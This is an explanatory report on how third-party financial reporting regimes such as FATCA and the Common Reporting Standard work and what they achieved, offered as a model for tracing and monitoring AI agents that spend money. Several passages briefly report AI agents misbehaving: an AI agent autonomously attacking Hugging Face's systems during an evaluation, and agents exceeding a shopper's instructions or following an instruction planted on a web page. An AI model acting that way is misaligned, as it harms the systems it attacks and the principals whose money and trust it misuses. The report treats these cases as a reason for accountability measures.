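# Financial transparency regimes as a model for monitoring AI agents' transactions

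## Why governments made banks report, and why AI agents raise the same question

Financial transparency regimes are the rules through which governments learn what people own and earn at banks, funds and other financial firms. Tax offices and financial supervisors need to know what people do with money, but those people may have good reason not to tell them. Governments therefore usually ask a third party that already keeps the records, such as a bank or an employer. Since 2017, more than 100 countries have made their financial firms report the accounts of foreign customers, so that the data reaches the tax offices of the countries where those customers live. AI systems have now begun to buy and pay on behalf of people and companies, and regulators, banks and card networks are asking whether someone should identify these systems too, and perhaps report on what they do with money.

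### Third-party reporting

Economists use the term third-party reporting for a rule that requires someone other than the taxpayer to tell the authorities about the taxpayer's income or assets. Employers report wages, banks report interest, and the tax office compares these figures with the taxpayer's return. Anyone who leaves out interest knows that the tax office already has the bank's figure and will probably notice the omission without sending an auditor.

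The best-known evidence comes from Denmark. In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns. Tax officials thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year, randomly chosen people in both halves received letters threatening an audit. Evasion was less than 1% on income that third parties had reported, but widespread on income that only the taxpayer reported, such as earnings from self-employment. Self-employed people may differ from wage earners in other ways, so this gap alone does not show that third-party reporting reduces evasion. The letters are better evidence, because they raised the income that people reported by themselves but had no effect on income that third parties had already reported, where there was almost no evasion left to correct.

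Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026), in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, point to the threat of audits and penalties as the reason banks report truthfully. Third-party reporting can fail even within one country if the reporter shares in the gain from a false report, as when an employer and employee agree to understate a wage. It therefore needs a reporter that has little to gain from lying and an authority that can punish the reporter if it does.

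### Offshore accounts and exchange on request

An offshore account puts the bank that would report it beyond the tax office's reach. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) gives the example of a French household with savings to deposit. A French bank automatically reported the income to the French tax office, but if the household chose a Swiss bank, nobody reported it and the tax office had to rely on what the household chose to declare. Boas and colleagues cite estimates that about 8% of the world's household financial wealth was in tax havens in the late 2000s and early 2010s, and that most of it was undeclared.

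Governments first tried exchange of information on request. In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, threatened sanctions against tax havens that would not sign at least 12 treaties allowing such requests. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose model convention those treaties follow, listed 42 havens that fell short. Within five days all of them had promised to comply, and the G20 declared the era of bank secrecy over. Havens signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year.

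The treaties had two weaknesses. The first was that governments had to request information case by case. The French tax office could not ask Switzerland for a list of French residents with Swiss accounts. It had to name a taxpayer and show that the information was "foreseeably relevant", which in practice meant having a well-documented suspicion. But most of the evidence for such a suspicion was in the bank records the tax office was trying to get. Johannesen and Zucman report that the United States made only 894 requests under its more than 80 treaties between 2006 and 2010. In 2008, a single Swiss bank admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Even if every request had concerned a different client of that bank, the requests would have covered fewer than one in twenty of them.

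The treaty network also had many gaps. With 52 havens and some 220 possible partners, complete coverage would have required about 11,000 treaties. From 2004 to mid-2011, the havens concluded or amended 861. Almost a third of the treaties they signed in 2009 were with each other. These counted towards the required 12 but did not help any other country collect tax.

A French case shows how a wealthy client could exploit gaps in the treaty network. In the months after France and Switzerland amended their treaty in August 2009, someone taped one of France's richest people and her wealth manager discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts worth $160 million. The manager had concluded that it was too risky either to leave the money in Switzerland or to bring it home, so he suggested Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France. The money eventually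 returned to France after the tapes became public and newspapers covered them at length.

Many others seem to have reasoned as the manager did. Johannesen and Zucman obtained confidential figures on deposits in 13 havens, broken down by the depositor's country. A treaty between a country and a haven cut that country's deposits there by about 11%, while its deposits grew in havens with which it had no treaty. Two years into the crackdown, total deposits in havens were no lower than at the start. The figures mix households with companies and do not identify the owners of shell companies, so tax evaders may have responded by more than 11%. Defenders of the treaties argued that even a small chance of detection deters some people, but according to *Tackling tax evasion*, a summary in Economic Policy of later research on haven deposits, the effect of exchange on request wore off over time.

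So governments dropped the requirement of suspicion. In 2010 the United States passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which makes foreign financial firms report their American customers. The G20 endorsed automatic exchange among other countries in 2013, and the OECD issued the rules for it, the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), in 2014. Under both FATCA and the CRS, firms report foreign customers' accounts every year, whether or not anyone suspects the owner.

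This fixed the obvious fault, but enforcement across borders remained difficult. Denmark cannot easily audit or fine a bank in Singapore, and Singapore collects no extra tax when that bank reports its Danish customers correctly. When automatic exchange began, nobody knew whether third-party reporting would work across borders.

### AI agents that spend money

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps with little human input. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note published by the International Monetary Fund, gives the example of a buyer who tells an agent to get the latest book on a topic, on any platform, at the best price. Banks have paid bills automatically for decades, but in a standing order a person fixes the payee, the amount and the date beforehand. In the book example, the agent works out all three. The note describes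 this as a change from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay".

Adoption is at an early stage. When Davidovic and Tourpe wrote in April 2026, most such products helped people find and compare goods, and a human usually approved the purchase. But Gordon's *‘Know your agent’* (2026) cites a McKinsey forecast that agents could steer as much as $5 trillion of consumer spending by 2030.

Up to three parties are responsible for different parts of an AI agent's work. The principal is the person or company the agent acts for and whose money it spends. The operator runs the agent, and the model maker built the AI model that does the reasoning. When a traveller asks a booking app to find and pay for a flight, the traveller is the principal, the company behind the app is the operator, and the AI laboratory whose model the app uses is the model maker. One party can have more than one role. For example, a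 manufacturer that runs its own purchasing agent is both principal and operator.

None of these parties sees everything, and neither does anyone on the receiving end. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap in the common case where an operator rents a model over the internet. The model maker can see the text that goes into and out of the model and the customer account it belongs to, but not what the agent then does in the world. A merchant or a victim sees the agent's actions and perhaps a network address, but not the model or the account behind them. The paper treats the operator as the agent's owner. If the principal is someone else, as with the traveller, an investigator must also connect the operator to the principal.

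Their main example is a 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Its staff detected and contained an autonomous attack on their systems and began to reconstruct it. Separately, OpenAI discovered that something had gone wrong in one of its own evaluations. It became clear that OpenAI's agent had carried out the attack only after the two investigations were connected. Although OpenAI was both the operator and the model maker, leaving only one company to trace, the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to find out whom to contact.

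Chocron and colleagues accept that human attackers leave the same gap and that investigators can close it in a single case by piecing together platform records, financial trails and court orders. They worry about the number of cases, since each one takes a separate inquiry across several organisations. A tax office relying on exchange on request was in much the same position. It could get an answer about one person if it already knew whom to ask about, but it could not do this for 19,000 people.

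The comparison with tax evasion is loose in one respect, because a tax evader knows what there is to hide, while an agent's principal may not know that anything happened. The agent may have misread its task or followed an instruction planted on a web page. An honest principal might therefore welcome a report that an evader would fear. Current law gives little help in deciding who should pay in such cases. According to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), no legally recognised framework exists for delegating payment authority to an AI agent, and *AI Identity* (2026) found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents.

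### From "know your customer" to "know your agent"

Financial firms must already verify who their customers are and who owns them, a duty called "know your customer" (KYC). These checks assume that a human approves each payment. Davidovic and Tourpe therefore ask regulators to consider moving towards "know your agent" (KYA) requirements, under which any software that moves money would carry a verifiable identity linked to a legal entity. They cite Ayers (2026), *AI agents could be worth $236 billion by 2034*. Ayers runs Socure, a company that sells identity checks, so the article may overstate how urgent the need is. Ayers also cautions that an agent's identity is only as trustworthy as the check on the person or organisation behind it.

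In September 2026, without waiting for regulators, the payments company Ant International began work with Mastercard and Visa on a shared framework for recognising trusted agents, as Gordon reports. By November, Daly (2026), in *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*, had listed pilots at Visa, BILL, Billtrust and J.P. Morgan's Kinexys. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published guidance that month. According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, the regulator is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and start transactions, move money or arrange borrowing.

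Most of these efforts aim to trace an agent back to a person or company that can answer for it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) calls this "thin" identity and argues that it is unlikely to be enough, because human accountability can solve only a small share of the problems agents will cause. The paper also calls for a "thick" identity, which would single out the agent itself so that the law could give it incentives. Financial transparency regimes offer a precedent only for thin identity, because they all ultimately identify a human or a company.

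### Three devices that people often confuse

Discussions of "KYC for agents" tend to conflate three things that financial firms do for the authorities. The three differ in what triggers them and in what the authority receives.

| Device | When the firm acts | What the authority gets | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | When a customer arrives, and again during the relationship | Nothing automatically; the firm keeps the file | Know your customer |
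| Periodic account report | Every year, for every account that the rules cover | The owner's name, the balance and the year's income | CRS, FATCA |
| Transaction alert | When a payment looks suspicious | Details of that payment and the reason for concern | Suspicious-transaction report |

Suppose a dentist in Lyon opens an account in Singapore. The bank checks the dentist's identity and address. Once a year it reports the account's balance and the totals for interest, dividends and sales of securities, and this report is passed on to the French tax office. If the dentist wires money to a company that the bank suspects of smuggling, the bank sends an alert to the authorities in Singapore. The yearly report does not show the French tax office that payment.

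The CRS collects periodic reports, so nobody can use it to watch transactions. This limits its use as a model for monitoring agents, where the main concern is what they spend. If an agent took in a million dollars through an ordinary bank account during the year and paid it all out again, a CRS-style report might show only a zero balance and a few dollars of interest. A supervisor looking for fraud would want alerts on single payments, while yearly totals might be enough for a tax office looking for undeclared income. Both would depend on the identity check, since a report or alert under the wrong name is of little use.

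None of the three devices records what the principal allowed. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, which is the central problem in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Tax reporting never had to address this problem, because a dividend is taxed the same whether or not the owner approved the investment. When an agent makes a payment, authorisation can determine whether it was a purchase, a mistake or a theft. Several designs now add a mandate, a recorded and often cryptographically signed statement of what the agent may buy or pay.

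Whether similar duties would work for AI agents depends first on what those duties achieved with people and companies. That means asking how account data travels from a bank to a foreign tax office, how much evasion this stopped, where the remaining money went, and which accounts still escape. It also means asking what customer checks and suspicious-transaction reports catch, and at what cost. For agents, the questions are who sees their payments, whether anyone can reliably tie an agent to a person responsible for it, what reporting its transactions would achieve, and where such a duty would fail.

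## How account data travels from a bank to a foreign tax office

In 2024, tax authorities sent one another data on more than 171 million accounts worth nearly €13 trillion, according to the OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025). By November 2025, 116 jurisdictions (some of which, such as the Cayman Islands, are not countries) had begun to exchange data under the CRS. In every jurisdiction, financial firms send the data to the local tax authority. That authority forwards it to the tax office in the customer's country, which tries to match it to a taxpayer.

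Suppose the dentist in Lyon owns a company in Cyprus, and the company opens the Singapore account and deposits $2 million. Boas, Collin and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS*, collected CRS figures from 16 countries and found that people hold more of their wealth through such companies in financial centres than elsewhere.

### Which firms report

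Besides banks, reporting institutions under the CRS include insurance companies, asset managers, firms that hold securities for clients, and many trust companies and corporate service providers. Boas, Collin and colleagues note that a jurisdiction typically has about ten times as many reporting institutions as ordinary banks. These firms report on bank deposits, shares, bonds, fund holdings, swaps and some insurance contracts. If the dentist owned a holiday flat in Singapore directly, no firm would report it under the CRS, because a flat is not a financial asset.

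### How the bank finds the customer's tax residence

When a customer opens an account, the bank asks for a self-certification, a signed form listing every country where the customer is tax resident and the tax number used there. The bank must check the form against the documents in its KYC file. If the dentist claimed to live in Dubai but had given the bank an address in Lyon, the bank would have to ask for an explanation before accepting the form. For accounts that already existed when the CRS began, banks could use the address on file or search their records for other signs of residence abroad, such as a foreign phone number.

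The bank does not ask the French tax office whether the dentist lives in France. A false form can therefore get through if it agrees with the other documents, and some firms do not compare the form with them properly. The OECD's *Peer reviews of the effectiveness of implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025) describes audits in one unnamed jurisdiction, where auditors found accounts with no self-certification and many more for which the firm had a form but had not checked that it was reasonable.

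If a bank has no information that points to a country of residence, it reports the account as "undocumented". No foreign tax office can use such a report. The number of these accounts fell from just over a million in 2020 to about 311,000 in the latest figures. Many firms had mistakenly used the label for any account without a self-certification, even when they had the customer's address, and correcting this accounted for much of the fall.

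### How the bank classifies a company

The bank must also establish the Cyprus company's own tax residence. But a report about the company would help the French tax office only if it also named the dentist, and whether it does depends on how the bank classifies the company.

A company is active if less than half of its income is passive, such as interest, dividends and rent, and less than half of its assets produce passive income. A consulting firm or a dental supplier would normally qualify. The bank reports only the active company itself and does not have to look for its owners.

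A passive company is one that fails this test, typically because it mainly holds investments. It may do little more than hold its owner's savings, so the bank must identify the people who own or control it. The bank usually already has their names from its KYC checks. If no single person owns enough to count as controlling the company, the bank names a senior manager instead. According to Boas and colleagues, one report always goes to the company's country of residence, and for a passive company others go to the countries where its beneficial owners or directors live.

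An investment entity earns its money by trading or investing in financial assets. Firms that manage other people's investments qualify, and so does a private company with a single owner if a professional manager decides how to invest its money. Under the CRS, an investment entity is itself a reporting institution, so it or a firm acting for it must report the owner. The bank that holds its account has no duty to do so.

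The dentist's company could fall into any of these classes, and each produces a different set of reports.

| Class of the Cyprus company | Who reports | What Cyprus learns | What France learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | The Singapore bank | The company has an account in Singapore | The dentist controls the company that owns the account |
| Active | The Singapore bank | The company has an account in Singapore | Nothing |
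| Investment entity | The company or its manager, in Cyprus | A French resident owns the company | The dentist owns a stake in the company |

If the company is active, the Cypriot tax office receives the report and has no duty under the CRS to find out who owns the company or tell France. *When Bankers Become Informants* (Bomare and Collin, 2025) points out that nobody receives a report if an active company is based in the same jurisdiction as its bank, or in one outside the CRS. If the dentist moved an active company from Cyprus to Singapore, the bank would have a domestic customer and nothing to report. Moving a passive company would not prevent a report, because the bank would still have to look through it to the dentist.

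Two further exemptions apply to companies. The CRS does not cover companies listed on a stock exchange. The bank also need not review a company account opened before the CRS began, as long as its balance stays below $250,000. This threshold does not apply to accounts held in an individual's own name.

The customer declares the company's class, and the bank must check the declaration against the evidence it has. An evader therefore has a reason to present a passive company as an active one. With an investment entity, the dentist may control the company that has to report on the dentist, which makes third-party reporting close to self-reporting. The CRS limits this risk for professionally managed investment entities based outside the participating jurisdictions. Their banks must treat them as passive and look through to their owners.

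### What the report contains

The bank sends the customer's name, address, tax number, date of birth and account number, along with the account balance and the year's total income and gross proceeds from sales.

Suppose the Cyprus company is passive, and in one year its account earns $30,000 in interest and $20,000 in dividends and receives $300,000 from selling shares. France receives all these figures under the dentist's name. If the company bought the shares for $280,000, its gain was only $20,000, but the report does not give the purchase price. The tax office can see that the money exists and earns income, but it must ask the dentist for more information before it can work out the tax.

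When several people own an account, the bank files a report for each of them. If the dentist had a brother in Berlin who owned half of the company, France and Germany could each receive a report showing the full $2 million, and Cyprus would receive one as well. So the worldwide total of €13 trillion probably overstates the actual wealth. Boas, Collin and colleagues found that only some countries correct for this double counting.

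### How the data reaches the foreign tax office

The Singapore bank sends its reports to Singapore's tax authority, which checks their format and sorts them by country. The authority has until 30 September of the following year to send them abroad, so French officials might not learn until September 2025 about interest the account earned in January 2024. All the authorities exchange reports through the Common Transmission System. The Global Forum, an international body hosted by the OECD that oversees tax transparency, manages this system.

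Singapore needs a legal basis to send the data. The OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025) explains that nearly all exchanges rest on a multilateral tax convention and a more detailed agreement between the tax authorities. A country that joins both does not start exchanging data with every other member at once. Singapore sent data to 50 partners in 2018 and 86 in 2025, while Switzerland went from 36 to 83. These networks grew much faster than the bilateral treaties described earlier, because countries no longer had to negotiate separately with each haven.

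A country that wants to receive data must also show that it can keep the data secret. The Global Forum assesses each country's safeguards before the first exchange and again afterwards. Curaçao suspended exchanges in 2025 while it reviewed its own arrangements. The CRS is also reciprocal, so a country must normally be able to collect and send data if it wants to receive any. Boas and colleagues observe that this effectively excludes a number of low-income countries, whose tax offices may lack the means to run such a system. Some jurisdictions choose to send data without receiving any, typically because they have no income tax and so no use for it.

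When the file arrives in France, the tax office has to find the dentist in its own records. Boas and colleagues describe this step in Denmark, which receives about 650,000 reports a year. The Danish tax agency compares the tax number, name, birth date and address in each report with its register and gives the possible match a score. It accepts only matches that score above 99% and considers all of them correct, although the score is not a probability.

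A tax office can easily match a report to a taxpayer if the report includes a correct tax number. It may fail to find a match if it has only a misspelt name and an old address. According to the OECD, three-quarters of jurisdictions have improved their collection of tax numbers in recent years, and reports on individuals now almost always include a date of birth. Companies are harder to match because they have no identification number that is valid worldwide, and a foreign bank often lacks the number a company uses at home. If a passive company has several owners, the receiving countries also have to identify each of them.

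### FATCA and the position of the United States

FATCA, the model for the CRS, also makes firms look through certain companies to their owners. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so FATCA covers an American who has lived in Paris for thirty years. The CRS goes by tax residence, so a bank using it would report the same person to France.

The two regimes differ most in how they put pressure on banks. Under FATCA, a foreign institution that refuses to take part loses 30% of the interest, dividends and certain other payments it receives from the United States. The American payer deducts the money before sending the rest. A bank that earned $10 million a year on American bonds would lose $3 million, even if none of its customers had evaded tax. The United States can therefore penalise a bank in Singapore without inspecting it or asking a Singaporean court for help. Almost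 all financial institutions have agreed to share information, according to Boas and colleagues. The threat gives banks a strong reason to sign up, but it is less clear that it makes their reports accurate, because American officials still cannot easily check a foreign bank's files.

In many countries, privacy law prevented banks from sending customers' data directly to the American tax authority. The United States therefore negotiated agreements with other governments, mostly between 2012 and 2014. Under the most common type, a bank reports to its own country's tax authority, which sends the data to the American one. The first reports arrived in 2015 and covered accounts held in 2014. Britain copied the approach for its Crown Dependencies and Overseas Territories, including the Isle of Man and the Cayman Islands, and replaced that scheme with the CRS in 2016.

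The United States has not joined the CRS. It sends some data to other countries under its FATCA agreements, but much less than it receives. The reciprocal version of the agreement covers interest on individuals' bank deposits, along with dividends and other income from American sources, but not account balances or the proceeds of sales. When a company holds the account, American banks do not have to report its foreign owner. If the dentist's Cyprus company moved its $2 million from Singapore to Miami, France would no longer receive a report about the money.

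In these agreements, the United States acknowledges the imbalance and, as the OECD notes, makes a political commitment to adopt regulations and to "advocate and support" legislation that would bring its reporting up to an equivalent level. That commitment does not oblige Congress to pass anything. Other countries also cannot apply the same pressure in return, because a bank can give up Danish bonds far more easily than American ones.

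### Who checks the reports

The CRS has no withholding tax to back it up, so enforcement depends on the bank's home country, which gains no tax revenue from accurate reports. Singapore, for example, would have to pay for the auditors and might lose business, since customers who want secrecy could move to a centre with laxer checks. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council* on automatic exchange mentions the need for a "level playing field" among financial centres, which it expects a single standard to provide. But a single standard does not remove a country's temptation to enforce it less strictly than others do.

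Reciprocity helps a little, because a country that wants good data about its own residents has a reason to keep its partners satisfied. A jurisdiction without an income tax lacks this reason, so pressure from other governments matters more there.

The Global Forum organises that pressure through peer review, in which officials from participating jurisdictions assess one another. They first check whether the right laws exist. By November 2025, 114 of the 118 jurisdictions assessed had legal frameworks that were fully or substantially in place. The reviewers then check whether the system works in practice, where the results are worse. Boas and colleagues cite the OECD's 2023 assessment, which rated 36% of 101 jurisdictions non-compliant or only partially compliant.

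In figures published in November 2025, the OECD rates 68 of 108 jurisdictions as "on track", 19 as partially compliant and 21 as non-compliant, so 37% fall short. Some jurisdictions may have improved after 2023 without a change in their rating, because reviewers completed most of these assessments in 2022 and the update mainly added jurisdictions that had joined later. Six of the 21 non-compliant jurisdictions have since closed the main gaps in their laws.

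The ratings also count every jurisdiction equally, whatever the size of its financial sector. Switzerland, Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands are all on track, while the Bahamas, Panama and the Seychelles are non-compliant. Therefore, the share of offshore wealth in poorly rated places is probably well below 37%. But Boas and colleagues warn that the reported proportion of failing jurisdictions may be too low, because peer review can miss collusion between banks and their customers.

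Most problems arise in collecting the data rather than sending it. The reviewers rated eight of the 21 non-compliant jurisdictions, including the Bahamas and Belize, as on track for the exchange itself. These jurisdictions forwarded the files properly but did too little to ensure that firms had filled them in correctly. A foreign tax office may therefore receive a neat file on time and be unable to tell which accounts are missing.

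A second, more thorough round of reviews began in 2023. Assessors visit each jurisdiction and meet tax officials, financial supervisors and representatives of the reporting firms. By November 2025 they had made 91 visits to the 99 jurisdictions in the first group. The results are due to be published in 2026.

According to the same OECD report, about 80% of jurisdictions require all reporting institutions to register, but only 64% require a firm with no foreign customers to file an empty return. Without the empty return, authorities cannot tell a firm that has nothing to report from one that ignores the law. Unregulated investment entities are especially hard to find because they do not appear on any list of licensed banks. One jurisdiction with many foreign-managed companies now asks those companies about their status in the forms they file with the company registry.

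More thorough checks resemble an ordinary audit. In one jurisdiction, auditors interview a firm's compliance staff and read its procedures, then take a full list of its accounts and inspect the documents behind a sample. They finish with a plan that the firm must follow. Since 2022, authorities have carried out more than 2,400 in-depth reviews covering over 20,000 institutions and have reviewed the written procedures of some 35,000. They found about 700 institutions substantially failing to comply. They also found about 1.9 million accounts in 2022 and 1.8 million in 2023 that firms had reported wrongly or not at all.

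Firms reported about 165 million accounts in the latest year for which each jurisdiction had figures, so the known errors amount to roughly 1% of that number. The true rate must be higher by an unknown amount, because auditors examined only some firms and a sample of their accounts.

Penalties were rare at first because many authorities preferred to help firms correct their mistakes. Jurisdictions now use them more readily, and they reported more than 4,400 penalties to the second-round reviewers, for faults such as late filing and poor checks on customers. A dishonest customer may face less risk than the bank, because the OECD still finds jurisdictions that have no power to punish a false self-certification.

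### The amended standard

The OECD adopted the first major revision of the CRS in August 2022 and finalised it with the G20 countries the following year. The OECD's *Consolidated text of the Common Reporting Standard* (2025) explains that the revision extends reporting to certain electronic money products and to digital currencies issued by central banks. It also extends reporting to indirect investments in crypto-assets, for example through a fund or a derivative, while a separate framework covers crypto-assets held directly. The revision also exempts genuine non-profit organisations.

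Under the old text, firms could disagree about whether electronic money had to be reported. If a customer kept money with a payment provider instead of a bank, the provider might conclude that it had nothing to report. The amendments settle that question for the products they cover.

They also tighten the checks on customers. Rosemont's *OECD CRS 2026*, a guide for financial firms, explains that from 2026 customers with more than one tax residence must disclose them all. Previously they could use the tie-breaker rules in tax treaties to name just one. Reports on companies must also give the role of each controlling person, although firms can delay this until 2028 for older accounts if they do not have the information in electronic form. If a new customer's self-certification is missing when a report falls due, the bank can temporarily use its KYC data instead.

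The amended CRS is not yet in force everywhere. Of the 124 jurisdictions that the OECD was monitoring in November 2025, 84 planned to make their first exchanges under the new rules in 2027, so their firms had to apply them from the start of 2026. Some of the 84 were still completing their legislation. The other 40 planned to start exchanging one to three years later. More than 60 jurisdictions had signed the international agreement that allows them to exchange the additional data.

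Orbitax's *OECD Tax News* reports that Switzerland's government approved its changes in early December 2025 and that South Africa issued its regulations in the same week. Monaco adopted the amended rules through a protocol with the European Union, effective January 2026. Orbitax reports that the Maldives, Ukraine and Sint Maarten have also signed the agreement on additional data. Until the slower jurisdictions adopt the changes, a French resident's electronic money may be reported if the provider is in one country but not if it is in another.

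## How far automatic exchange reduced offshore tax evasion

Researchers have measured the effect of automatic exchange most fully in Denmark, where it closed about 70% of the offshore tax gap, the tax lost because residents do not declare income and assets held abroad. In South Africa, foreign income on tax returns doubled, but taxpayers still declared only about half of what foreign banks reported. Earlier studies relied on total bank deposits in tax havens, which showed money leaving but not whether its owners began to pay tax.

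### Bank deposits in tax havens

The Bank for International Settlements collects figures on how much the residents of each country keep in banks abroad. *Hidden Treasures* (Beer, Coelho and Leduc, 2019) uses these figures from 1995 to 2018 for banks in 39 countries and depositors from more than 200.

Deposits also rise and fall with interest rates and financial crises, so comparing the years before and after an agreement would mislead. Economists often correct for this with a method called difference-in-differences. They take the change in a group that a policy affects and subtract the change in a similar group that it does not affect. Suppose French deposits in Jersey fall by 30% after France and Jersey begin automatic exchange, while deposits from a country that has no agreement with Jersey fall by 10%. Economists using this method would assume that French deposits would have fallen by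 10% anyway, and attribute the other 20 percentage points to the exchange. This estimate is right only if deposits from both countries would have changed by the same percentage without the exchange.

Beer and colleagues added another comparison because an agreement can also affect ordinary business. A tax treaty, for example, gives investors more certainty and may attract deposits that have nothing to do with evasion. They therefore estimated the effect separately for havens and for other countries, then subtracted the second estimate from the first. If French deposits in Canada rose by 5 points relative to their comparison group after a similar agreement, the estimated effect on hidden money in Jersey would be a fall of 25 points instead of 20. They also accounted for all the main kinds of agreement at once, because countries that sign one often sign another, and the estimated effect of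 one can include the effects of the others if they are left out.

One study found that automatic exchange reduced foreign-owned deposits in havens by about 25%. It estimated that agreements to exchange information on request reduced them by 8% to 12%, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Other studies, which cover different years, agreements and havens, found that deposits fell by about 12% to 35% after automatic exchange.

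Researchers disagree about which countries are havens, so Beer and colleagues repeated the analysis using a statistical model that classified the jurisdictions, instead of a set list. Again, only automatic exchange had a clear effect. But the model classifies jurisdictions partly by how their deposits respond to information exchange, so this check is not fully independent.

Changes in offshore deposits are an imperfect measure of changes in tax evasion. If a French resident empties an undeclared account in Singapore to buy a flat in Dubai, deposits in Singapore fall but France still collects nothing. Evasion can also end without any change in deposits, if the account holder keeps the account and starts declaring it. The deposit figures also exclude shares, bonds and funds, and they count money that a French resident holds through a Panamanian company as Panamanian.

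Many deposits also belong to companies and people with nothing to hide. But before the reforms, taxpayers failed to report more than 90% of offshore financial wealth, according to the EU Tax Observatory's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (2026), so much of the private money that left havens was probably undeclared. Researchers needed records on individual taxpayers to find out what the owners of that money did next.

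### Hidden money that returned to Denmark

In the latest version of their study, dated September 2026, Boas and colleagues linked the roughly 650,000 account reports that Denmark receives each year to data on the income, wealth and foreign bank transfers of the whole population. The transfers were especially useful because Danish banks had given the tax authority records going back to 2005. Someone who emptied a Swiss account in 2014 would never appear in a CRS report, because Switzerland sent its first reports in 2018, but a transfer of that money to Denmark would appear in the bank records.

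The study compared two kinds of payment from tax havens. The first was transfers people received from their own accounts, which might be hidden savings being repatriated. The second was payments from someone else's account, such as wages, fees and travel expenses, which the CRS gave nobody a reason to change. The two moved in parallel from 2005 to 2012. They diverged in 2013, when the G20 endorsed automatic exchange, and the gap widened quickly over the next two years, before most havens had sent any data. Transfers from people's own accounts rose by 150% relative to the other payments and remained higher until the data ended in 2019.

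Almost all of this increase came from the richest 1% of Danes, and more than half came from the richest 0.1%. The whole average effect came from about 5% of the people who received money from their own haven accounts, those who got more than 500,000 kroner (about $80,000) in at least one year.

The results barely changed when Boas and colleagues excluded the 192 people who used Denmark's tax amnesty of July 2012 to July 2013, which might have explained some of the transfers. They also found that in countries that are not havens, transfers from people's own accounts and from other people's accounts moved together, as one would expect if the CRS caused the change in havens.

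The researchers then examined whether the returning money had previously escaped tax. For every 100 kroner that someone brought home, their recorded wealth in Denmark rose by about 100 kroner, but their declared foreign wealth did not fall, as it should have if they had been declaring the money. Three years later, the same 100 kroner added about 4 kroner a year to declared financial income and 2.2 kroner to income tax. Danish banks report their customers' accounts automatically, so owners could not easily keep hiding money they had brought home.

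Boas and colleagues estimate that automatic exchange caused Danes to bring home 13.2 billion kroner, or about $2.1 billion, between 2013 and 2019. In 2019, foreign banks reported that Danish households held 25.2 billion kroner in their own names in havens. If the repatriated money had stayed there, the figure would have been 38.4 billion, so repatriation reduced it by about a third. That reduction is close to the falls in the deposit studies, although those include money that moved elsewhere.

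The estimated amount depends on the comparison group. The researchers get 13.2 billion kroner when they compare transfers from people's own haven accounts with payments from other people's haven accounts. They prefer this comparison because they can follow those payments from 2005, whereas the data on other countries begin in 2010. The estimate falls to 7.2 billion if they instead use transfers from people's own accounts in countries that are not havens. Those transfers rose by 60% between 2012 and 2019, while transfers from people's own haven accounts rose by 180%. Combining both comparisons gives 13.8 billion.

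### Accounts that Danes began to declare

Other Danes left their money abroad and started to pay tax on it. About 15,000 people declared foreign interest or dividends in 2015, and almost 50,000 did so in 2020. The number had already been growing slowly, but if that trend had continued, it would have been about 30,000 lower in 2020.

The timing suggests that the CRS caused the increase in declarations. People with accounts in countries that first collected data for 2016 began to declare more often that year, and people with accounts in countries that first collected data for 2017 did so a year later. A general change in attitudes to tax would not have followed this schedule.

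Most people who began declaring foreign income had small accounts. The number declaring less than 1,000 kroner (about $160) rose almost sixfold, while the number declaring more than 100,000 kroner showed no clear break in trend. Many of the new declarers probably had modest savings in an ordinary foreign bank, since most of those who began to declare income for 2016 and 2017 had accounts outside the havens. Rich Danes who had been hiding large sums more often brought the money home.

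Boas and colleagues attribute about 63 million kroner of newly declared income in 2020 to the CRS. From typical interest and dividend rates, they infer that this income came from about 6.0 billion kroner of wealth. They assume that the CRS had no effect on people with more than 100,000 kroner of foreign income, which may make their estimate too low. This group's declared income had been growing since 2006, and it grew faster in 2014 and 2015, shortly after the CRS was announced. But the group is small and its income varies a lot from year to year, so it is unclear whether the CRS caused the faster growth.

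### How the estimate of 70% adds up

To turn these amounts into a share of the tax gap, the researchers estimated how much wealth Danes would have hidden without automatic exchange. They added the 53.1 billion kroner that foreign banks reported in 2019 for accounts in individuals' own names, 11.1 billion for accounts that banks appear to have left out, and the 13.2 billion that had been moved back to Denmark. This gave about 77.5 billion kroner that Danes would have held abroad. Judging by earlier tax returns, they would have declared 47.4 billion of this anyway and hidden the other 30.1 billion.

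| What happened to the hidden wealth | Billion kroner | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Owners brought it home | 13.2 | 44% |
| Owners began to declare it | 6.0 | 20% |
| The tax office could now find it by auditing the owners | 3.6 | 12% |
| It remained out of reach | 7.3 | 24% |

The wealth in the first three rows adds up to 22.8 billion kroner, or 76% of the total. Boas and colleagues report about 70% because they round the shares to 40%, 20% and 10%. The audit figure of 3.6 billion comes from an experiment with random audits. Auditors had found about 1.0 billion of it, and the rest is money that the tax office could find but had not yet looked for. Counting only the 1.0 billion lowers the 76% to 67%.

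These percentages describe wealth. They match the share of lost tax only if each hidden krone would have owed roughly the same amount.

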